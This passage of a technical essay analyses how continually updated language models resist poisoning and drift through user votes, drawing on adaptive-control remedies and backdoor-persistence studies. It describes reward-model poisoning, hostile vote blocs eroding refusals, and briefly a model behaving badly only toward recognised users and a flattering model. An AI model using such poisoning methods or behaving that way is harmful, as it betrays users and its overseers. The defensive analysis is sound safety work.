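*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes a defense against bursts of hostile data, with a guarantee that depends on how long an attack lasts rather than how many examples it contains. The method trains a separate classifier on each recent period and takes a majority vote among the latest ones. Suppose there are five classifiers, each trained on two consecutive months of data. An attack confined to one month can corrupt at most two of them, so if the other three agree, their answer wins the vote however many examples the attacker submitted.

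The same protection delays legitimate changes. With five classifiers trained on one month each, a sudden, lasting change in preferences would take three months to change the majority vote. Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting news headlines into categories, where classifiers can vote on a label. Long written answers would need another way of combining models.

### Do honest updates remove the behaviour?

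Several studies have measured how later clean training affects an implanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples reduced the success of a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to nearly zero. Examples that directly contradicted the behaviour worked much faster, with about 100 cutting the success of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The models and behaviours differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they fit the condition in the vote arithmetic that honest data must address the same question as the hostile data.

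Poisoned data can lose its influence more slowly than a forgetting factor would suggest. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, the backdoor's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. Under exponential forgetting, the influence would halve at regular intervals. The rate also depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into training, even among backdoors that all started with nearly perfect success.

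In other experiments, some of the implanted behaviour survived. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Harmless fine-tuning cut the rate of an implanted behaviour from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and later reinforcement learning left the remainder largely unchanged. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that three further passes of clean fine-tuning did not remove a poisoned behaviour from a 14-billion-parameter model. According to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), methods designed to stop a model from forgetting older behaviour can also help an implanted behaviour survive.

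Later training can even strengthen the behaviour if the reward model is corrupted. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added poisoned comparisons equal to about 1–5% of the original data to make a model mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. They trained a reward model on the combined data, then repeatedly trained a language model on the answers the reward model scored highest. In most of their experiments, one round of this training at least doubled the frequency of the intended mentions. The attack succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. A reward model trained on clean data rarely picked such answers until they made up most of the candidates, so retraining the reward model on honest votes might stop the amplification early.

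As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how long a behaviour implanted through ordinary users' votes survives later rounds of honest votes. Hillel and colleagues did not test later updates. In the persistence experiments, the attacker controlled training examples or supplied the model, and the later clean training did not use new user votes.

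## What keeps a continually updated model from drifting, and what does each remedy cost?

Control engineers have several remedies for drift, windup and bursting, and most have a counterpart in post-training. Many of these remedies limit how far or how fast data can move an estimate, so they also slow or block some changes that users want. The proofs below cover linear estimators and the controllers built on them. The experiments on language models mostly measured skills such as mathematics, so we are only inferring that the same methods would protect a model's values.

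### Leakage

The simplest remedy is a constant pull towards a fixed point. For a gradient method, the update becomes

θ_new = θ_old + η · φ · (y − φ·θ_old) − ρ · (θ_old − θ_0),

where η is the learning rate, θ_0 is the fixed point (often zero) and ρ is the strength of the pull. Control engineers usually write ρ as σ and call the method σ-modification, or leakage. A simulation in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) illustrates the need for it. Under a persistent disturbance and without leakage, the controller's parameter estimates grew without limit, even though it regulated the output very well.

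The pull toward a fixed point keeps the estimate from fully following a permanent change in preferences. Suppose η and ρ are both 0.01 and each vote measures the preference directly (φ = 1). The estimate settles where the two pulls balance, halfway between the fixed point and the new preference. With ρ = 0.001, it gets 91% of the way to the new preference. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that the designer can't know the size of the remaining error in advance, because it depends on the unknown true parameter.

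### The two-direction example with an anchor

In recursive least squares, the initial guess loses weight as fast as the data do, so it can't serve as an anchor unless the algorithm renews it at every step. Lai and Bernstein, in *Exponential Resetting and Cyclic Resetting Recursive Least Squares*, renew the information matrix in this way:

P[k+1]^(−1) = λ · P[k]^(−1) + (1−λ) · R + φ_k φ_k^T.

In a direction without data, information now settles at R instead of shrinking to zero. Lai and Bernstein prove that P stays bounded even without persistent excitation.

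In the earlier chatbot example, λ was 0.99, votes on tone (A) arrived at every step, and none arrived on dangerous requests (B). With R = 100 in both directions, forgetting removes one vote's worth of information about B per step and the anchor restores it. After 500 silent steps, a single vote moves the estimate for B by 1%, compared with 61% without the anchor. A vote for 0 lowers the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.94 instead of 0.37, and three hostile votes in a row lower it to 0.92 instead of 0.17.

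The anchor also raises the information about tone from 100 votes' worth to 200. After a lasting change, each vote moves the tone estimate 0.5% of the remaining distance to the new value, so getting halfway takes 138 votes instead of 69. The estimate still reaches the new value eventually, because Lai and Bernstein's term anchors only the estimator's sensitivity.

A stronger version also anchors the estimate itself by adding the equivalent of R votes for the original value. The weight of these added votes never decays. Real votes on tone have a total weight of 100, the same as the anchor, so even if every voter changes their mind for good and votes at every step, the estimate moves only halfway to their new view. A weaker anchor lets the estimate move further but gives B less protection.

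| Anchor R | Shift in B from one vote after a long silence | Share of a lasting change in A that the estimate follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 16 | 6% | 86% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 20% |

With the drift and noise in that example, the best response after 500 silent steps was about 6%, so an anchor of R = 16 would be about right and R = 100 would be too strong. R can also differ between directions, so a developer could set it to 100 for dangerous requests and close to zero for tone.

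An anchored estimate responds least to changes on rarely discussed subjects. If B gets one vote every 100 steps, those votes have a combined weight of about 1 against the anchor's 100, so the estimate reflects only about 1% of a lasting change in the votes, however long people keep voting. This resistance to change may be useful for a well-founded safety norm, but it would also preserve a mistaken refusal to answer harmless medical questions.

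In their own simulation, Lai and Bernstein used a much weaker anchor, which carried about a twentieth of the information that good data supplied. While the data were good, their methods performed almost identically to ordinary forgetting. When the inputs shrank to a tenth of their size for 500 steps, the ordinary estimate became erratic and the anchored ones did not. The basic method needs more computation than ordinary forgetting, because its computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters instead of the square. For a reward model with 4,096 features, that means about 4,000 times as much computation. A second version avoids this increase by restoring the anchor one direction at a time.

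### Does a KL penalty work as an anchor?

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model is the counterpart of leakage in post-training. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its price for questions that have right and wrong answers. If the reference model is right with probability q, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the best model under the usual penalty is right with probability

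σ(log(q/(1−q)) + 1/β).

With q = 10% and β = 1, this is only 23%, because the penalty limits improvements as well as deterioration. With β = 0.1, it is 99.96%, so a weak penalty hardly restrains the model.

The same paper tests how well such penalties preserve skills. Three Qwen3 models learned mathematics and then trained on general chat by reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring their answers. In the table, a maths score of 100 means chat training caused no loss in maths, and 0 means the loss was as large as it was without a penalty. A chat score of 100 means chat improved as much as it did without a penalty.

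| Method | 0.6B: maths, chat | 1.7B: maths, chat | 4B: maths, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (the usual penalty) | 68, 85 | 26, 102 | −340, 78 |
| Forward KL | 71, 93 | 73, 98 | 45, 102 |
| Replay of correct reference answers | 74, 95 | 73, 98 | 43, 104 |
| CoKL, the paper's own method | 72, 101 | 75, 101 | 46, 104 |

Reverse KL averages over the new model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and so penalises the new model for dropping any of them. CoKL protects only the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the new model can drop wrong ones. It needs a way to verify answers, which is hard for values such as candour. The largest model lost more than four times as much maths skill with the usual penalty as with no penalty.

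One possible reason for such failures is that developers often compute the penalty on the wrong prompts. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, strongly predicts how much a model forgets. But Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this works only if the new and old tasks are similar. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn. A penalty computed on the current task's prompts reduced learning of new tasks and did not consistently improve final accuracy. They also prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

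M · √(H·D/2),

where M is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. For answers of 200 tokens, D = 0.0001 limits the loss to 10% of the range, while D = 0.01 guarantees nothing. By this reasoning, a penalty computed on this week's popular requests gives no guarantee about rare ones. The developer would have to include the rare requests among the prompts used for the penalty.

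KL penalties have also had discouraging results with other training methods. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Weak penalties barely reduced forgetting, and stronger ones could reduce new learning without restoring old skills. Reinforcement learning tends to forget less than supervised training, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty.

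There is less evidence on values, but it is somewhat more favourable. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty kept a model's position on immigration steady under PPO, but DPO shifted it despite using a reference model, so a fixed reference does not guarantee stable values either.

### Reference models that move

A reference model that the developer replaces at every release limits how far the model moves in each release, but not how far it drifts overall. In the earlier example of agreeable answers, with q = 10% and β = 1, a fixed reference keeps the probability of an agreeable answer at 23% however many rounds follow. With a new reference each time, the probability rises to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and then 94%. Each release has a KL divergence of at most 0.12 from the one before, but the fifth has a divergence of 1.96 from the original.

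The total divergence exceeds the sum of the divergences at each step because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Ten steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.01, produce a total divergence of about 1, compared with a sum of 0.1. A monitor that compares each release only with its predecessor would therefore miss most of the drift.

Luo and colleagues found signs that small weight changes accumulate over successive updates. Their method identifies the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises moving them away from their values in the previous version. With a squared penalty, which hardly resists small movements, the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy across the five tasks was 57.4%. With a penalty proportional to the distance, which resists small movements as firmly as large ones, it was 67.3%. They attribute the gap to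 this accumulation. Their experiment had only five stages, about as many as Composer could go through in a day.

A developer could use two penalties, one towards the last release with strength β₁ and one towards the original with strength β₂. In the exact solution, the log-odds of an answer then approach, over many releases,

original log-odds + (reward gap)/β₂.

The first penalty slows the change, and the second limits the total change. With β₂ = 1, the model in the example would never exceed 23%. A developer who wants to allow more change can occasionally replace the original reference after a deliberate review.

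### Leakage can cause bursts

Hsu and Costa showed that leakage alone can produce bursting (*Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, 1987). Rey, Bitmead and Johnson observed bursts in three kinds of adaptive system when the inputs were not persistently exciting (*The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage*, 1991).

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a process follows

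next output = 1.5 · output + control,

and the controller applies −θ · output. The correct θ is 1.5, and any value between 0.5 and 2.5 keeps the process stable. Once the output reaches zero, the data carry no information about θ. Leakage of 1% per step towards zero then lowers θ from 1.5 to below 0.5 in about 110 steps. After that, any small disturbance grows until the errors are large enough to push θ back up, and the cycle can begin again. Leakage towards 1.4 would cause no such trouble, so the fixed point has to be safe in its own right.

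*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes another option, called e-modification, which makes the leakage proportional to the size of the error. The leakage fades when control is good, so θ would stay close to 1.5 during the quiet period.

A language model could go through a similar cycle if its reference model is flawed, judging from how the mechanism works. Suppose the reference model flatters users, and training on their complaints removes the flattery from the updated model. Users then stop complaining. If later rounds use only new feedback, the KL penalty gradually brings the flattery back, until users complain again. Keeping some of the old complaints in every round would prevent this.

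### Hard limits

Projection sets a boundary on the estimate and moves the estimate back to it whenever an update would cross it. With a floor of 0.9 on the refusal score, the three hostile votes would leave the score at 0.9 instead of 0.17. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) confirms that projection prevented parameter drift in experiments on controlling pressure in a rocket system. It reports no well-defined procedure for choosing the boundary, and suggests first running the system without a boundary to see how far the parameters normally move.

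Even with projection, estimates can drift inside the permitted set. Tsakalis's simulated controller used projection but still burst repeatedly, because the permitted set included settings that made it unstable. The worst possible burst grows with the size of that set, and shrinking the set as data ruled out parts of it greatly reduced the bursts without hurting average performance. However, this improvement applies only when the true parameters are constant, and preferences change.

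No simple limit on a language model's weights corresponds to a limit on its behaviour, so the developer has to test what the model does and reject or correct versions that exceed a set limit. Nie and colleagues, for example, treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as unsafe. The drawback is that such a limit can block justified changes as well as harmful ones.

### A minimum of evidence

With a dead zone, the estimator ignores prediction errors below a threshold. Tsakalis used a threshold of 0.6 against a disturbance of at most 0.5. The bursts became much smaller, but the average error rose because the controller no longer corrected errors it could have removed. As with shrinking the permitted set, the guarantee against bursts fails if the true parameters change over time. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* notes that the designer may not know the bounds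 needed to choose the threshold. Engineers still use dead zones, and *Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) combines one with projection for cases without persistent excitation.

The counterpart in post-training is to require a minimum amount of evidence before any update. Suppose a developer changes the model's behaviour on a subject only after 400 votes show a shift of at least 7.5 percentage points, or three standard errors. If the other voters are evenly split, a bloc of 50 hostile votes among the 400 moves the share by about 6 points, which is too little to trigger an update. A bloc of 100 moves it by 12.5 points and does trigger one. On a subject with 100 votes a day, the developer has to wait four days for each decision, and a real change of 5 points would usually not lead to an update.

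### Forgetting only where new data arrive

Directional forgetting removes the cause of windup. In *SIFt-RLS* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024), each update splits the information matrix into the part to which the new observation adds information and the rest, and discounts only the first part. The inverse of the matrix, P, then stays bounded without persistent excitation.

In the two-direction example, votes on tone no longer erode the information about dangerous requests. That information stays at 100 votes' worth however long the model goes without a vote on dangerous requests, so a stray vote moves the refusal score by 1%. Tone keeps its usual memory of 100 votes and adapts fully to a lasting change, which the anchor prevents.

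But the estimator gives its old information about B full weight even after a long period without votes on B. If opinion on B changed during the 500 steps without votes, directional forgetting needs 69 votes on B to get halfway to the new value, compared with one for ordinary forgetting and about 17 for the optimal Kalman filter from the earlier example. If votes on B arrive once every 100 steps, 69 votes take 6,900 steps.

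Goel and Bernstein, in *A Targeted Forgetting Factor for Recursive Least Squares*, simulated a loss of excitation lasting 50,000 steps. When informative data returned, the estimate with ordinary forgetting jumped abruptly. The estimate with directional forgetting did not jump, but it converged slowly. The *SIFt-RLS* paper gives conditions under which the error of one version of directional forgetting vanishes for fixed parameters and noise-free data. Tsuruhara and Ito (2025) therefore overgeneralize in *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation* when they write that directional forgetting can't reach the true parameters even with persistently exciting data.

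A change detector can reduce the delay. In *Avoiding Windup in Recursive Parameter Estimation*, Stenlund and Gustafsson accept slow tracking in directions where the data provide little information, but raise the estimator's sensitivity tenfold when the evidence points to an abrupt change. In the two-direction example, this would cut the 69 votes to about 10. However, they knew which parameter had changed in their simulation, and a developer might not.

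For user feedback, the equivalent is to let a new vote replace an old one only on the same subject. A store of past feedback with a separate quota for each subject would do this, whereas a single store of the latest examples lets popular subjects crowd out rare ones. The developer has to define the subjects, and any subject without its own quota can still be crowded out.

In a deep network, separate quotas aren't enough, because training on tone can still change the weights that control refusals. Peng and Vidal describe gradient projection methods, which confine each update to directions chosen to protect earlier tasks but need extra memory. *Towards Continual Learning* finds that restricting the directions of an update preserved old skills more consistently than a KL penalty did. The choice of what to protect matters, since Luo and colleagues got a final accuracy of only 56.2% when they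 protected randomly chosen weights, compared with 55.9% without protection.

### Supplying the missing data

Control engineers can also add a test signal to the inputs, which disturbs the process slightly but keeps the data informative. Similarly, a developer can pay people to rate answers to rare requests. In a linear estimator, each rating's influence depends on how many ratings arrive within one effective memory. If they are evenly spaced, each has an influence of about 1% when there are about 100 per memory, and about 10% when there are ten.

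The cost therefore depends heavily on how much time the memory covers. At a million votes a day, a memory of 10,000 votes covers about fourteen minutes, so supplying 100 paid ratings on a rare subject in each period takes 10,000 a day. If the memory covers a week, each rare subject needs 100 paid ratings a week.

The developer can also have raters judge the kinds of answers that the model has stopped giving, which avoids exposing users to the dangerous ones. But raters' preferences may differ from users'. These answers also aren't on-policy, so a training method that assumes on-policy data has to correct for how the developer chose them.

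Replay takes less work because the data already exist. In the earlier supervised experiments, a replay budget of 1% prevented most of the loss of old skills, and in the maths-and-chat experiments, replay did about as well as forward KL. Peng and Vidal note that performance on old tasks can still dip when training on a new one begins, an effect called the stability gap. If a model is updated every five hours, users might receive it during such a dip.

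Replayed votes act as another anchor and add no new information about what people want now. In a linear average, if a fifth of the weight on a subject belongs to old votes that everyone would now reverse, the estimate moves only 80% of the way to the current view.

### Protections outside the estimator

Adaptive control helps less when voters coordinate, or when they like an answer today and regret it next month. To counter coordination, a developer can limit each account's influence. Suppose a subject gets 100 honest votes a day, each from a different account, and twenty hostile accounts cast fifty votes each. The attackers have 91% of the votes, but a cap of one vote per account per day would reduce that to 17%. Caps do little against someone who can create thousands of accounts, and they reduce the influence of the people who use the product most.

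To account for regret, the developer can ask users weeks later whether the advice worked, and give that answer more weight than their first reaction. This delay makes the feedback less current. If preferences move by one point a week, waiting three weeks adds three points of lag. Delayed ratings also apply to old versions of the model, so they may be more useful for testing whether a kind of answer serves people well than for on-policy training.

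An evaluation gate blocks a release that fails a test. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) evaluates continual post-training on both the gain in the new task and the loss on a fixed set of earlier abilities:

forgetting = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the new model.

A developer could apply the same formula to values, using tests of candour or refusals that are kept out of training. The comparison with the original model is essential because, if each release may score one point below the last, a model updated every five hours can lose ten points in just over two days.

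Gates also take time and produce false alarms. Each version has to answer about 2,200 test prompts for a gate to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 93% with 80% power. If a developer runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of harmless releases will fail at least one. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms but let more real drift through. The tests also have to vary the users' backgrounds, because the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments behaved badly only with users it had learned to recognise.

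If a fault gets through anyway, the developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Rollback discards any good updates made since that version, and training on the same votes again may recreate the fault. In recursive least squares, an engineer with a log of the votes can subtract the bad ones exactly. Deep networks have no equally simple method, so the developer has to return to a version from before the fault and retrain without the suspect data. The developer also has to restore earlier versions of the reference model and the replay store, because they can otherwise carry the fault into the restored model.

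| Remedy | Failure it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage, or a KL penalty towards a fixed reference | Unlimited drift | Follows real changes only partway, and can cause bursts if the fixed point is bad |
| Restoring information towards R | Windup | Slower tracking |
| Projection, or hard behavioural limits | Extreme behaviour | Allows drift inside the limits and blocks justified changes beyond them |
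| Dead zone, or a minimum of evidence | Reactions to noise and small blocs | Ignores small real changes and delays large ones |
| Directional forgetting, or quotas by subject | Windup and the loss of rare feedback | Slow to notice changes that happened during a silence |
| Paid ratings and sampling of rare requests | Missing evidence | Money, and raters who may differ from users |
| Replay | Loss of old skills | Holds on to outdated preferences |
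| Caps on each account's influence | Domination by a few accounts | Less influence for heavy users, and little protection against mass fake accounts |
| Delayed ratings | Rewarding answers that users later regret | Lag, and feedback on old versions |
| Evaluation gates with held-out values tests | Release of a model with a measurable fault | Testing time, false alarms and faults the tests don't cover |
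| Rollback | Continued harm after discovery | Loss of good updates, and retraining |
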